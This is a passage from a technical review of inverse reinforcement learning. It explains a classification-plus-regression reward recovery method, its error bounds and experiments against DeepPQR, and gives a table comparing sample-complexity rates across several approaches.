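and returns R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (the average of Q(s, ·) under π₀) + g(s). The first stage is a classification problem, to predict the expert's action from the state. In the second stage, each round computes the right-hand side with the current estimate of Q and fits a regression to the results. Recorded transitions from the expert are enough, and the user can choose any classifier and any regression method. Actions can be continuous too.

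The method recovers the expert's own reward only if the normalisation is true. In the two-state example, if we assume that action 1 is worth 0 in both states when it's really worth 1 in state 1, the method returns 0 for action 1 and −0.4 for action 2. These rewards explain the expert's choices perfectly but don't reflect its preference for state 1.

Comparing policies does not require recovering the true reward. As long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, using ln π(a|s) as the reward gives the same differences in value between policies as the true reward does. The normalisation matters when the environment changes or when the reward itself is of interest.

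The error bound depends on how well the data cover the reference policy. One coefficient, C₀, is the largest ratio π₀(a|s)/π(a|s). A second, C, multiplies C₀ by two similar ratios between state distributions. If d_π and d_Q measure the complexity of the classes used for classification and regression, the root-mean-square error of the reward is at most of order

(√(C₀C)/(1 − γ)) × (e + √(d_Q/m) + √(d_π/(p_min m))),

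up to logarithms. Here p_min is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action, and e measures how badly the regression class can miss its targets. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error in ln π affects the target in every round and accumulates over the horizon. At γ = 0.9 it multiplies the error by 10 and the required data by 100.

The choice of reference action can matter more than the discount. At λ = 0.04, the expert in the two-state example almost never takes action 2. With action 2 as the reference, C₀ is about 22,000 and C is at least as large, so the factor in front is at least 22,000/(1 − γ). With action 1 as the reference, C₀ is almost exactly 1. With either reference, the classification term contains 1/√p_min, or about 148, because rare actions make ln π hard to estimate.

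The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and co-authors that requires a reference action with a known reward. They used five-dimensional continuous states, γ = 0.9 and ten-step trajectories, with 100 repetitions and the same estimated policy for both methods. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. As the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

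GenPQR does better because its regression uses transitions from all actions, while DeepPQR estimates its central quantity only from transitions that follow the reference action. The experiments fixed the dimension and discount factor, so they don't test how the error depends on either.

### Comparing the routes

The table gives growth rates without constants or logarithms. The rate for Dexter and colleagues assumes that coefficients fall as the inverse cube of the index in each coordinate. ε has a different meaning in each of the other rows.

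| Source | Main assumption | Access to data | Target | Growth in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter and colleagues | Smooth transitions, margin β, γ below ½ | Simulator and the expert's full policy | One strictly valid reward | β^(−2 − D) |
| Kamoutsi and colleagues | Lipschitz transitions, good bases for R and V | Demonstrations and a simulator | One reward that makes the expert nearly optimal | K_R/((1 − γ)²ε²) demonstrations, ε^(−2 − D − D_A) simulator calls |
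| Lazzati and colleagues | Transitions and reward linear in p known features | Demonstrations and exploration | A grade for every linear reward | H³p/ε² demonstrations, H⁵p²/ε² episodes |
| Belomestny and colleagues | Entropy-regularized expert, Q-values of smoothness ν | Expert trajectory and exact transitions | The smallest compatible reward | ε^(−2 − D/ν) expert steps |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | Entropy-regularized expert, coverage, a suitable regression class | Expert transitions | The compatible reward that fits the user's normalisation | C₀C(d_Q + d_π/p_min)/((1 − γ)²ε²) expert transitions |

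D does not appear in the third and fifth rows, but their bounds still depend on the dimension. Approximating a function of D variables to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−D/ν) basis functions if only its smoothness ν is known. Substituting this number for d_Q and d_π in the last row gives ε^(−2 − D/ν), the same rate as in the row above. Substituting it for p gives ε^(−2 − 2D/ν) exploration episodes, because p appears squared. The number of simulator calls in Kamoutsi and colleagues' result follows the same pattern with ν = 1, except that the action dimensions also count.

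A short list of features avoids this growth only if it describes the problem accurately. The theorem for linear MDPs requires the features to represent the transitions exactly, an assumption that Lazzati and colleagues call too strong for most real applications.
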